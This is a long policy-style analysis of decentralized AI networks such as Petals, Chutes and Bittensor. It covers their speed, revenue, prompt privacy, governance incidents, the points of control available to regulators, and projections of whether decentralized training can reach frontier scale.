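The delay adds about the same amount of time for each server, so the longest chain loses the most speed. Raising the bandwidth tenfold made almost no difference in any of the three setups.

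The group also ran BLOOM on 14 real servers belonging to individuals and university labs in Europe and North America. They produced 0.83 tokens per second, so a 500-token answer would take ten minutes. A single machine with eight A100 chips had produced 3.95 tokens per second in the 2022 tests. But a researcher with only one graphics card would have to load the layers from ordinary memory one after another and would get at most 0.18 tokens per second, less than a quarter of Petals' speed.

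Splitting a model slows each answer more than it reduces the total work a network can do. With 12 servers and the 100-millisecond delay, eight people using the network at once each lost only about 20% of their speed, because a server can work on one person's token while another's is in transit. The 14 real servers could process existing text in large batches at 179 tokens per second. A split network is therefore much better at bulk jobs, such as sorting documents, than at conversation.

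Petals also keeps working when servers disappear. Each server stores intermediate results that are lost if it drops out, but the user's computer keeps a copy of everything it sent to that server and can resend it to another one with the same layers. Borzunov's group tested this on a smaller version of BLOOM, with 1% of transfers between servers failing. Petals still generated a 1,024-token text at 2.17 tokens per second, down from 10.7 without failures. A standard method that starts over after each failure didn't finish within an hour. When a group of layers loses all its servers, the remaining servers redistribute the layers among themselves. Stopping such a network by removing servers would therefore require removing so many that the rest could no longer hold the model.

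### Faster successors

Later systems mostly try to shorten the chain or the distances within it. *Parallax* (Tong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) assigns layers to machines using the same sum of computing time and delay per stage. It uses as few machines as possible for each copy of the model and keeps each copy within one region. In its best reported result, it completed 0.40 requests per second, compared with 0.11 for an earlier system called HexGen.

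The paper's test used seven high-end gaming cards in data centers, although its abstract mentions "real volunteer nodes". The average delay between machines was 10 milliseconds, and the model, Qwen3-32B, was less than a fifth the size of BLOOM. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well such a network would run on home computers on different continents.

*Distributed Generative Inference of LLM at Internet Scales with Multi-Dimensional Communication Optimization* (2026) introduces BloomBee, which compresses and schedules the messages between machines more efficiently. It achieved up to 1.76 times the throughput of Petals and another system. But its developers consider internet delays too long for quick replies, so they target offline jobs, where nobody is waiting for the answer.

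A network avoids most of this delay if each node holds a complete model. A 100-millisecond round trip then adds about that much time to the whole answer, instead of to every token. But each node needs much more expensive hardware, which rules out most home computers.

### How much Chutes serves

Own Your Mind's *Chutes*, a critical blog analysis, says Chutes earns by far the most revenue of any Bittensor subnet and offers more than 50 models. MPost's *Decentralized AI In Action*, an interview with the founder of a site that tracks Bittensor's subnets, reports 9.1 trillion tokens and 400,000 users for Chutes by early 2026. Neither figure is an independent count. According to Chutes' *Network Stats*, the company's user count leaves out people who use Chutes through other services, such as OpenRouter. The count may also include people with several accounts more than once.

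OpenRouter gives customers access to hundreds of models at many hosts through a single account. Its public rankings are better evidence because it handles the traffic itself. TAO Daily's *Chutes AI Emerges as Top Open Source Inference Provider on OpenRouter* cites them as showing that Chutes handled over 40 billion tokens a day, more than any other provider of open models. TAO Daily favors Bittensor, and the article is undated but apparently predates Chutes' use of secure hardware.

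Asplund (2026), in *3T+ token/day Coinbase of the inference economy*, puts OpenRouter's total traffic at more than 3 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, puts it at roughly 25 trillion in November. Forty billion tokens a day would be at most 1.3% of the June total and about 0.16% of the November total. These percentages are rough, since Chutes' traffic has probably changed since the ranking, and an eightfold rise in five months suggests that the two totals may not measure the same thing. Even so, the top provider of open models can handle a very small share of all traffic.

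Serving 40 billion tokens a day doesn't require a very large data center. If a model uses 40 billion parameters for each token, it needs 2 × 40 × 10⁹ × 40 × 10⁹ = 3.2 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. About 90 H100s could do this at 400 trillion FLOP per second each. Chips work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time, so the job would probably take a few hundred, which a few dozen owners could supply between them.

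DefiLlama, a site that tracks blockchain projects, puts Chutes' revenue at $440,000 to $495,000 a month from January to May 2026 and about $380,000 a month from June to August. (Its September figure is $74,000, but the series ends there, so the month is probably incomplete.) The total for January to March, $1.39 million, is close to the $1.3 million in 90 days that the Chutes team claimed, according to TAO Daily's *Full Recap of Chutes' NS*. However, card payments don't appear on a blockchain, so DefiLlama presumably gets at least some of its data from Chutes and isn't a fully independent check on the team's claim.

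### Who runs the interface and who sees the prompts

Miners supply Chutes' machines, but customers reach them through an ordinary web service. Chutes gives developers one central address for requests and another for managing accounts. Every request must carry a key the company issued. Chutes keeps a balance, usage quotas and a list of permissions for each account, and customers can pay by credit card or in TAO. People who don't write software can use a chat page on the Chutes website.

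Chutes has already used its control over accounts. Its *From Volume to Value* describes how three or four companies sent commercial traffic through its $20 monthly subscription, using up to $6,400 worth of computing per account. Chutes changed its subscriptions and moved heavy users to paying by the token. This rule was commercial and did not concern content, but Chutes could limit an account for dangerous use in the same way if it knew about the use. To bill customers, it must record how much each account uses, but not what they write.

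A prompt sent through OpenRouter to Chutes passes through both services' systems before reaching a miner's machine. Without secure hardware, the owner of that machine could read the prompt in memory. Petals has a similar weakness, even though no server holds the whole model. Borzunov and colleagues warn that whoever runs a server with the first layers can work out the user's text from the numbers it receives, and they advise people with sensitive data to use only servers they trust. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) instead divides the model between a trusted local device and one untrusted server.

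Chutes labels the models that run on secure hardware. Miller explains that prompts to these models travel encrypted, and only the code in the machine's protected area can read them. This hides the text from the machine's owner, but a company that passes the request on still sees whatever travels outside the encryption, and whoever runs the account knows who is paying.

Two incidents in late 2026 showed the limits of this protection, though neither involved Chutes. Miller reports that attackers read prompts at Phala, a company that serves models only on secure hardware, because a server was running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At NEAR AI, the hardware worked as intended, but an attacker used a flaw in the software inside the protected area to run malicious code there. Miller knows of only one professional audit of any of this software, from 2025.

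When secure hardware works as intended, it also makes misuse harder to notice. A miner who wanted to refuse requests for help with a weapon couldn't identify them, because the hardware hides the text from the miner. The network would have to run any filter inside the protected area, where code can read the text.

Providers' promises about logs are also hard to verify from outside. Between July and November 2026, researchers at the security firm Dragos sent nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords and links to AI hosts and watched for anyone who tried to use them. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that data had leaked from at least three hosts. Several resellers on an inference marketplace could read and keep prompts with standard logging tools, and a setting meant to prevent storage didn't always work. A regulator investigating misuse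 might therefore find records that a provider had promised not to keep, but couldn't rely on finding them.

### Whether such a network has an off-switch

Kryś and colleagues report that people working on decentralized AI recognize a "no off-switch" problem but have no clear solution. Whether a served model can be switched off depends on whether the target is its weights, its interface or the machines that run it.

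Nobody can recall weights that are already public. If Chutes stopped offering a model, its miners might still have their copies, and anyone could download another copy. A split model that nobody had published or saved in full would be lost if every node holding a particular group of its layers deleted them, but Chutes and Petals both serve models that are available elsewhere.

An interface is much easier to close. After the Dragos findings, OpenRouter removed three hosts and suspended 125 other connections from its list of those covered by a promise not to store prompts, according to Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft*. Reports differ on which three. ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* names Together AI, Phala and Novita, while Miller names Phala, AtlasCloud and GMICloud.

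Phala is on both lists. According to Miller's data, OpenRouter had been sending it 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent nothing after 11 November. A private company thus stopped about as much daily traffic as Chutes once had on OpenRouter, without physical access to the machines. But OpenRouter offers many models through more than one host, so most customers could probably keep using the same model through another host.

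Closing Chutes' web service would similarly cut off customers, even if every miner's machine kept running. Someone could build a new interface, but they would have to get miners to accept requests from it and customers to find it, and regulators could then target them too.

Petals is harder to shut down at this level. It had a chat website, which its operators could shut down, but users can run the Petals software on their own computers. The software finds servers through a directory that participants maintain together. Newcomers need at least one participant's address to join, so blocking well-known addresses would make joining harder, but it wouldn't disconnect existing participants.

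Owners have to supply chips and electricity, so they need a reason to keep their machines running. Petals didn't pay its contributors, so its capacity depended on goodwill, although Borzunov and colleagues suggested rewarding contributors with points. Chutes pays its miners, but most of the money doesn't come from customers. Own Your Mind estimates that Chutes receives 22 to 40 times as much in new tokens as it earns in revenue.

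That ratio may be too high. It is based on revenue of $1.3 to $2.4 million, which implies a subsidy of about $52 million. DefiLlama's revenue figures add up to $3.5 million for the first eight months of 2026, or about $5.3 million a year. If the $52 million is also an annual amount, the subsidy is about ten times revenue. Even at that ratio, customers provide less than a tenth of the money, so cutting them off would at first cost the miners little.

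The subsidy is much less secure than the ratio suggests, because miners receive it in Chutes' own token, whose price can fall. In late November 2026, DefiLlama showed the token down 35% in a month and 90% below its June 2025 peak. Miners can rent their chips to someone else when the tokens no longer cover their costs, so whoever can change the subsidy has more power over the machines than any customer does.

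## Who can steer or stop a network: two incidents at Bittensor

Bittensor pays its miners through a blockchain, and a few people can stop that blockchain or change its rules. They used this power after a theft in July 2024, and it was the main issue in a dispute in April 2026, when the team behind Covenant-72B left the network.

### The theft and halt of July 2024

Bittensor users manage their accounts with software from PyPI, a public repository of Python software. In May 2024, someone used leaked login details to upload a fake version, according to *Bittensor PyPi Hack* (2024) by Manifold, a company that runs a Bittensor subnet. Only one file differed from the genuine version, and it sent users' secret keys to a web address that closely resembled that of the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor.

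The attacker used the keys on 2 July. The table combines Manifold's account with the foundation's, which comes from The Block's *Bittensor identifies vulnerability behind $8 million exploit in post-mortem* (2024).

| Time (UTC) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 19:06 | The attacker starts emptying accounts | The Block |
| 19:20 | The attacker starts moving TAO to another blockchain, Ethereum, through a transfer service called a bridge | Manifold |
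| 19:26 | The foundation notices unusual transfers | The Block |
| 19:31 | Manifold and the bridge's team shut the bridge | Manifold |
| 19:41 | The foundation puts the chain validators behind a firewall, which halts transactions | The Block |

Bittensor uses proof of authority, under which only approved computers, called chain validators, can add blocks to the blockchain. These are separate from the validators that score miners. The foundation controlled the chain validators, so it could stop all transactions without a vote 15 minutes after noticing the theft.

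The attacker still took about 32,000 TAO, worth $8 million. Shutting the bridge helped because only 3,000 TAO had passed through it by then, and the attacker, unaware of the shutdown, sent another 10,000 that got stuck.

The foundation called the restricted state "safe mode". In a statement that CryptoSlate quotes, it said the chain was still producing blocks but permitted no transactions, so nobody could transfer or stake tokens. The foundation also suspended regular software updates, according to CoinGape's *Bittensor Down Security Breach Triggers Network Shutdown TAO Token in Freefall*. ChainCatcher's *A mechanism is being established to ensure the safety of funds* (2024) reports that on 5 July the foundation was still working to restore normal operation.

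The firewall did not cover the miners' machines, which could presumably go on training models or answering prompts. But validators submit their scores as transactions, so the network could no longer adjust payments to the quality of the work.

The chain froze again on 20 May 2025, according to Shin's *The Bittensor Halt*. This time the cause was apparently a software fault, and users again depended on the foundation. BitGo, a company that holds cryptocurrency for clients, was still waiting on 22 May for the foundation to finish a fix, according to its incident log, reproduced in IsDown's *Delay processing TAO transactions* (2025).

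### Covenant AI's departure

Covenant AI ran subnets 3, 39 and 81, the first of which had trained Covenant-72B. On 9 April 2026, a month after the model's release, Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. He called the network's governance "decentralization theatre" and accused Jacob Steeves, one of Bittensor's two founders, of punishing his team.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) sets out Dare's allegations. Its *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports the answer Steeves gave the next day.

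| Dare's allegation | Steeves's answer |
|---|---|
| Steeves suspended the payment of new tokens to Covenant AI's subnets. | He has no ability to do so. He sold some of his tokens in the three subnets, which affected payments as any other sale would. |
| He took away the team's power to moderate its community channels. | He temporarily stopped Dare from deleting posts that contained honest criticism, then restored the ability. Dare remained a moderator. |
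| He deprecated the team's subnet infrastructure on his own authority. | He isn't sure what this means. |
| He put pressure on the company with large, visible token sales during disputes. | The sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams, and he has the right to trade. |

The two accounts of the payments are closer than they look, because Steeves may have lowered the subnet's payments even if he couldn't turn them off. A subnet's share of new TAO depends on the market for its token, so a large holder can reduce the subnet's income by selling, without any special access. TAO Daily's *Bittensor isn't going anywhere. Neither is Const* (Const is Steeves's online name) puts his public account at about 279,000 TAO, or $70 million, the second-largest on the network.

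It is less clear how much harm the sales did. If they were as small as Steeves said, their direct effect was probably minor, although other holders may have followed his example. He also said that the three subnets weren't running and were "burning" nearly all of their payments, destroying the tokens instead of giving them to miners. If so, the miners had little income left to lose. Nobody had independently confirmed Dare's allegations at the time, according to BTC-ECHO's German report *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*.

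Dare reportedly sold tokens as well. TAO Daily's *Locked Stake & Conviction* and macrozack's community newsletter, *Breaking of the Covenant*, both describe a sale of subnet tokens worth about 37,000 TAO. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) says he sold TAO itself, for about $10.2 million. A sale that size would be visible on the blockchain, but none of the three sources gives a transaction or account number for checking it. TAO Daily and the newsletter also sided with Steeves.

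TAO's price fell from $338 to $285 within two hours of Dare's announcement and later to about $262. The announcement and the reported sale came so close together that the fall can't be attributed to either alone.

### What the documents confirm

Dare also made the broader claim that Steeves effectively controls the "Triumvirate", a group of three that approves changes to the blockchain's software. Steeves did not answer that claim.

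According to Blockworks' *Bittensor Token Transparency Filing*, only the Triumvirate can pause or upgrade the blockchain, and two of its three members can approve a change. TAO holders have no vote. CVJ.ch had reported in March 2026 that a "Senate" of the twelve validators with the most stake also votes on upgrades, but Blockworks found no such step in the software.

The Triumvirate's members are employees of the Opentensor Foundation, which has not published their names. Steeves ran that foundation until February 2026, two months before the dispute. He is now a core developer at the Rao Foundation, which develops the blockchain's software and operates the chain validators. The filing therefore supports Dare's claim that a very small group controls the network. Given his history, Steeves plausibly has a lot of influence over that group, but the filing doesn't show that he directs it.

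His statement that he can't suspend payments also doesn't address what the keyholders can do together. In July 2026 they approved an upgrade that changed the formula for dividing new TAO among all subnets, as Arbos explains in *The V431 Upgrade* (2026) on Bittensor's website. They could presumably also approve a formula that pays a particular subnet nothing.

### Subnet 3 under new management

Steeves restarted subnet 3 four days after Dare's announcement and renamed it Teutonic. TAO Daily's *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking* (2026) reports that he replaced the subnet's scoring system even though Dare still held the owner key, the password that identifies a subnet's owner. This probably worked because validators run the scoring software themselves, so those with most of the stake could switch to his rules.

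The key was still worth money because its holder normally receives the owner's share of payments. Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's token because Dare could still drain the pool of money behind it.

One of Bittensor's founders wrote the new system for subnet 3, one of the three abandoned subnets, and announced its plans. BlockEden.xyz says that miners restarted all three from open code "without a central operator", which hardly describes subnet 3. The open code made a quick restart easier, but someone with money and standing in the network still had to organize it.

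The new system is a contest. Each miner takes the current best model, trains it further with any data and hardware, and submits the result. The scoring software tests both models on the same texts, and the challenger wins only if its average error is lower by a margin very unlikely to be due to chance. The winner receives all of the payments to miners until another model beats it. Each miner trains alone and improvements come one after another, whereas participants in Covenant-72B merged their updates every round.

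Steeves promised a model with one trillion parameters, and BlockEden.xyz reported that the run would take place in the second half of May 2026. There is no public sign that it did. The subnet finished training a model with one billion parameters in April and started training another with 3.3 billion, according to TAO Daily's *Everything Bittensor Shipped in 7 Days*. Steeves later announced one with 24 billion.

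Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a competition from 2 June to 10 August 2026 in which 203 of 2,163 challenges succeeded. The resulting model had 8.6 billion parameters, less than 1% of the promised trillion.

Dendrite Holdings reports that its model averages 62.3% on eleven benchmarks, compared with 57.6% for Covenant-72B, which is more than eight times larger. This would be impressive if it held up, but nobody has independently reproduced the scores. The developers don't identify the training data or say whether anyone checked it for benchmark questions. They also left out the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, so users can't run the model properly until they find the right one.

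A training-compute threshold would be hard to apply to this contest because the rules didn't require miners to report how many tokens they trained on. A regulator would have to ask the trainers of all 203 winning versions for this figure and decide whether to count the 1,960 failed challenges.

### A new rule for replacing owners

On the night of Dare's announcement, Steeves said Bittensor would invent a form of subnet ownership based on locked tokens. The July upgrade introduced it. Holders can lock a subnet's tokens in support of a candidate, who builds a score called conviction. Once a subnet is more than a year old and total conviction exceeds 10% of its tokens, ownership passes to the candidate with the highest score.

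Suppose a subnet has one million tokens and a challenger permanently locks 120,000. At the rate Arbos gives, the challenger's conviction reaches about 76,000 after 43 days and 104,000 after 86 days, which passes the 100,000 threshold. But tokens the current owner locks count in full immediately, so the owner could wait almost three months and then keep the subnet by locking 120,000 of their own. Manifold Labs' *Conviction Will Be Quiet* concludes that challengers will win only when the owner can't afford to respond.

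An owner who has left and sold most of their tokens is in exactly that position, so the rule suits subnet 3 well. Arbos doesn't say whether the subnet has changed owners. Steeves was evidently still involved in August, since Teutonic-I names him as first author.

### What happened to the trained model

A copy of Covenant-72B, with the description by Lidin and colleagues, was still available on Hugging Face after the company left Bittensor. CVJ.ch reports that the model's developers released the weights under the Apache license, which lets anyone copy and republish them.

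Some of Bittensor's supporters saw this as proof that the network is decentralized. In TAO Daily's *Subnet Owners Respond to the Covenant Exit*, a co-founder of another subnet argues that decentralized training will continue with or without Dare. The survival of the weights is weak support for this claim, because any open model can outlive the company that made it, even if it was trained in a single data center. Subnet 3's restart under Steeves is better evidence, since training did continue, but it still depended on him to lead it.

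### The points of control

The two incidents point to seven places where someone could interfere with a network like Bittensor.

| Point of control | Who has it | What they can do | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain validators | The Rao Foundation | Stop all transactions | Miners' machines and published weights |
| Upgrade keys | Three employees of the Opentensor Foundation | Pause the chain, or change the rules on payments and ownership | Copies of the software that others run as a separate network |
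| Subnet ownership | Whoever holds the owner key | Write scoring rules and collect 18% of payments | Validators who switch to other rules |
| Large token holdings | Wealthy investors, including Steeves | Lower a subnet's income by selling, or compete for its ownership | Miners who will work without payment |
| Code repositories | Whoever can publish new versions | Change the software that participants install | Versions already installed |
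| Weight hosting | Companies such as Hugging Face | Remove a public copy of a model | Copies on other computers |
| Exchanges and bridges | The companies and teams that run them | Block or trace transfers and make tokens harder to sell | Direct trades between users |

The first two are the most powerful but the least precise. CVJ.ch counts more than 128 active subnets, and halting the chain to end one training run would stop payments on all of them. A regulator concerned about a single model would do better to start with the subnet's owner, who may be easy to find. For instance, Astrid Intelligence, the British public company that issued the stock-market announcement *Subnet 127 update*, holds the owner key to subnet 127. Chutes would be more complicated. TAO Daily quotes its owner as saying that the team consists of several independent corporations with no chief executive.

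A long halt of the blockchain could still drive most miners off the network, even if nobody interfered with their machines, because they need the payments to cover their costs. They could copy the blockchain's open-source software and start again, but their new token would be worthless until people wanted to buy it. This pressure works only on networks that pay participants, so it would not work on Petals, which has neither a token nor a blockchain.

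The foundation may also lose its ability to stop the chain. Blockworks reports plans to let token holders choose who runs the chain validators, and Steeves has published a roadmap that aims for full decentralization by about December 2027. If Bittensor carries out these plans, many operators would have to agree to a halt like the one in 2024, and some of them might be in countries that would not cooperate.

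## Estimates of how large decentralized training can become

The largest decentralized training run so far used about a thousandth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Closing that gap would require training methods that still work at a much larger scale and enough people willing to contribute chips. In December 2025, after reviewing more than 100 papers on decentralized training, Epoch AI concluded that a frontier-sized run over the internet is probably feasible, but that decentralized developers are unlikely to gather the computing power for one this decade.

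### Growth rates and the catch-up time

Epoch AI found that decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20 times a year, while frontier runs were growing about 5 times a year. If D is the FLOP of the largest decentralized run and F that of the largest frontier run, the two are equal after t years when

D × 20^t = F × 5^t

which gives

t = ln(F / D) / ln(20 / 5)

For a gap of 1,000, this is 6.91 / 1.39, or 5.0 years. Epoch AI estimates 5.5 years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000.

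Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026, is still the largest decentralized run with a published token count, at about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The gap is again about 1,000-fold, which would put the catch-up in early 2031. But Grok 4 came out eight months before Covenant-72B. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year over those months, the largest would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by March 2026, which would widen the gap to about 3,000-fold and move the catch-up to around the start of 2032.

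The frontier figure is uncertain because companies rarely publish their training compute. Epoch AI labels several of its estimates speculative, and its estimate for Claude Opus 4 ranges from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Frontier compute also doesn't rise with every new model. Epoch AI believes that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. However, a fourfold error in the gap changes the catch-up time by only one year. The growth rates affect it far more. Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of 4 to 6 times a year for frontier runs, and the table also includes slower growth for decentralized ones.

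| Growth of decentralized runs per year | Growth of frontier runs per year | Years to close a gap of 1,000 | Years to close a gap of 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 times | 4 times | 4.3 | 5.0 |
| 20 times | 5 times | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| 20 times | 6 times | 5.7 | 6.6 |
| 14 times | 5 times | 6.7 | 7.8 |
| 10 times | 5 times | 10.0 | 11.6 |
| 7 times | 5 times | 20.5 | 23.8 |
| 5 times | 5 times | Never | Never |

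There are good reasons to doubt the estimate of 20-fold growth a year. A 600,000-fold increase over five full years works out to only 14-fold growth a year, so the rate depends on which runs and dates mark the start and end of the trend. The starting point was also tiny. Dividing the largest run in the study by 600,000 gives about 10¹⁸ FLOP, which one H100 can do in about 40 minutes. Growth from such a low base is easy at first, since a project can multiply its size by renting a few servers.

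Recent growth has been much slower. The largest run grew eightfold in the 16 months between INTELLECT-1 in November 2024 and Covenant-72B in March 2026, or 4.8 times a year. That is slightly less than the frontier's rate, so at this pace the gap would never close. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, and one well-funded project could change the rate. But the runs since Covenant-72B have been smaller. Pluralis-8B used about a fifteenth as much compute. BrandingBuzz.Agency's *Distributed AI Takes Center Stage as Exploit Summit Charts Bittensor's Next Chapter* (2026) reports that at a conference in September 2026, the Chutes team announced an 8-billion-parameter run that cost $6,500. At the March 2026 rental price for H100s, $6,500 buys less than 1% of the compute used for Covenant-72B.

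The two trends also can't both last until decentralized runs catch up with frontier runs. Epoch AI put the world's stock of AI chips at 15.7 million H100-equivalents in late 2025, and Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that total AI compute grew 2.6-fold in a year. Suppose the stock keeps growing at that rate until mid-2031, the catch-up date in the December study, and each H100-equivalent does 400 trillion FLOP per second. If frontier runs kept growing fivefold a year, one run would then need about three-quarters of the world's AI chips for 100 days, and a decentralized run of the same size would need another three-quarters. Longer runs and faster number formats would lower these shares, but at least one of the trends would almost certainly have slowed by then.

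Epoch AI also estimated that the largest active network, Covenant AI's, was about 300 times smaller than a frontier data center, although the number of tokens processed in the Covenant-72B run implies a gap of more than 4,000 times. Data centers have grown since. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that SpaceX's Colossus 2 now has 110,000 Nvidia GB200 chips and 440,000 GB300s. If the GB300s are no faster than GB200s at 8-bit calculations, and 30% of the chips' capacity goes to useful work, the site could train at about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. That would be roughly 90,000 times faster than the Pluralis-8B network, which averaged about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in June.

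### Folding@home, Bitcoin and idle chips

To judge how much longer decentralized networks could keep growing, Epoch AI looked at how many machines other projects had attracted. The largest volunteer computing project to date is Folding@home, whose participants simulate how proteins move. It peaked at 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second during the COVID-19 pandemic. At that rate, 100 days of computing would total 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as the training runs for GPT-4 or Llama 3 and twice the EU threshold.

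This calculation assumes that a brief peak would last more than three months. Alexander Long of Pluralis, who argues in favor of decentralized training, writes in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that the network's normal capacity was much lower. The machines were also weak. Gensyn's *GPT@home* counts two million devices at the peak, which together did only as much computing as about 6,000 H100s in ordinary use. Few of them could have held a useful share of a large model in memory.

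Folding@home also gives each volunteer a separate piece of work, so the computers don't have to synchronize their results. In training they do, and the model gets worse as the number of nodes rises. Epoch AI's rough rule is that every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the required compute by 1.5, which means two million nodes would need about 17 times as much compute. The 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP would then be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a data center. Nobody has tested the rule anywhere near that scale, so the true penalty could be very different.

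Bitcoin shows how much equipment people will buy when a network pays them. Epoch AI started with a mining company's estimate that equipment for 10¹⁸ guesses per second costs $30 million, including buildings and power supply. The whole network made about 943 times as many guesses, so its equipment was worth roughly $28 billion. Epoch AI rounds this to $30 billion and estimates that the same money would pay for a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

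None of Bitcoin's mining chips could take part in such a run. Training consists almost entirely of floating-point operations, and the chips do one fixed calculation that, as Long acknowledges, uses none. Miners could reuse some of their buildings and power connections, but they would have to buy AI chips. The comparison therefore shows how much money a payment scheme can attract, and it applies only if an AI network can pay as well as Bitcoin does.

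Bittensor pays far less. BTC-ECHO's *Anthropic-Gründer horcht auf* reports that the network has issued 3,600 TAO a day since December 2025. At $262 each, the price after Covenant AI left, that is about $340 million a year. Miners across all subnets receive 41% of this, or $140 million, which would rent about 7,000 H100s around the clock at $2.35 an hour each. This estimate is rough because it leaves out any extra value in the subnets' own tokens, but it is close to Folding@home's peak and far below a frontier data center.

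In theory, idle AI chips are the largest source of computing power for decentralized training. Epoch AI notes that the biggest data centers in late 2025 each held about 300,000 H100-equivalents, less than 2% of the world total, so a small share of the world's idle chip time could match one of them. It considers this unlikely because a project could reach only a fraction of those chips. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States since 2022. A network built on idle AI chips would therefore probably depend heavily on owners whom the US government could regulate.

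Epoch AI concludes from Folding@home and Bitcoin that decentralized runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold and that the present growth rate could last another three to six years. These figures are inconsistent, because at the present rate of 20-fold a year, a 50-fold increase takes 1.3 years and a 5,000-fold increase takes 2.8. Three to six years would fit growth of only 4-fold a year, which is the rate at which the gap to the frontier shrinks. Even in the Bitcoin case, then, decentralized runs would reach their limit of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in late 2028, when frontier runs on the present trend would be about 30 times larger. This gives more reason to doubt that decentralized runs will catch up than Epoch AI's text suggests.

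### One company with 23 sites

Jaime Sevilla also wrote Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* (2025), with Anton Troynikov, two months before that study. It examines whether a shortage of electricity at any single location would hold back the largest training runs. It too uses the word "decentralized", but for multi-site training, in which one company owns all the machines.

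One estimate assumes a data center next to each of 23 gas-fired power plants in the eastern United States, each plant with 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. A 4,800-kilometer ring of fiber-optic cable would connect the sites, which together would have 10 gigawatts, powering about 3.7 million chips. In 100 days they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times the size of Grok 4's.

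The sites in such a network could exchange full gradients after every batch, as chips in a single data center do, so they wouldn't need DiLoCo. Sevilla and Troynikov assume a model with 72 trillion parameters, 4 trillion of them used for each token, and calculate that a batch should take about 4.8 seconds. Each exchange then has to finish in about a quarter of a second to lengthen the run by no more than 5%. The gradient is 72 trillion × 16 bits, or 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bits. A link of 6 petabits per second carries that in 0.19 seconds, and light takes another 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the cable.

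That link is 100 million times faster than a household upload, but it would add little to the cost. Sevilla and Troynikov estimate $290 million for the cable and $120 million for the switches, compared with $90 billion for the data centers and $150 billion for the racks of chips. They still expect companies to prefer single large campuses where they can get the power, because a network of sites adds points of failure and requires permits in many states. Their estimate also assumes that the power plants could lend that much capacity, which they admit is unlikely for these plants.

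A regulator could easily find projects of this size. Even the smallest site would draw 300 megawatts, and a company can't lay thousands of kilometers of cable in secret. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz add that only about a dozen companies own data centers that could provide enough compute for frontier models, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips ended up. This argument depends on the projects being enormous. Sevilla and Troynikov say in a note that splitting a run over more than 1,000 very small data centers would bring few benefits, "except perhaps for concealing them".

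### Methods or machines

Expert opinion on whether frontier models can be trained across ordinary computers has shifted. Transformer's article reports that Ege Erdil, then also at Epoch AI, considered it almost impossible because the internet is too slow and unreliable. The December study calls it likely feasible, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) reaches a similar view using a model of the costs and losses of such training.

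Epoch AI bases its optimistic estimate on INTELLECT-1, which used 6 × 10²² FLOP. Stronger compression could in theory allow a model eight times larger over the same connections. Developers usually increase the amount of training text in proportion to model size, so compute grows with the square of model size, here 64-fold. Sending data while the nodes continue to train might double the model size again and quadruple the compute. Together, these changes would bring the total to about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU threshold.

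Covenant AI's Covenant-72B tested the first part of this. The model is seven times the size of INTELLECT-1 but was trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times the compute. Training it on proportionally more text would have taken about 50 times the compute of INTELLECT-1. The network connections would have allowed this longer run, since the nodes were computing 94.5% of the time, but 160 chips would have needed years to finish it. This supports Epoch AI's view that decentralized training is now limited by a shortage of machines rather than of methods.

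Marin, an open project outside the token networks run by the nonprofit Open Athena, is training a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token. It will process 18 trillion tokens, which takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is five times as much as Covenant-72B took, and more than any token network has gathered for a single model. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the compute, and pretraining should end on 1 December.

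Supporters of decentralized training reply that the right incentives will attract enough computing power. Long made the fullest version of this case in 2024. He conceded that volunteers would never be enough, since Folding@home peaked at less than a hundredth of the computing power that Meta planned to buy in one year. But Bitcoin miners, who are paid, drew an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, compared with 240 megawatts for Meta's chips. Long concluded that a network that pays its participants could assemble more computing power than any company, and so train the best models. He argued that a higher cost would then matter little, because users switch to whichever model is best.

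Some of his cost arguments haven't held up in later training runs. He expected contributors to save on cooling because their machines would be scattered, and to use hardware they already owned for other purposes. Covenant-72B ran on servers with eight data-center chips each, and even in Pluralis-8B, most machines had far more memory and bandwidth than a home computer. Such equipment needs cooling, and somebody has to buy or rent it for the training run.

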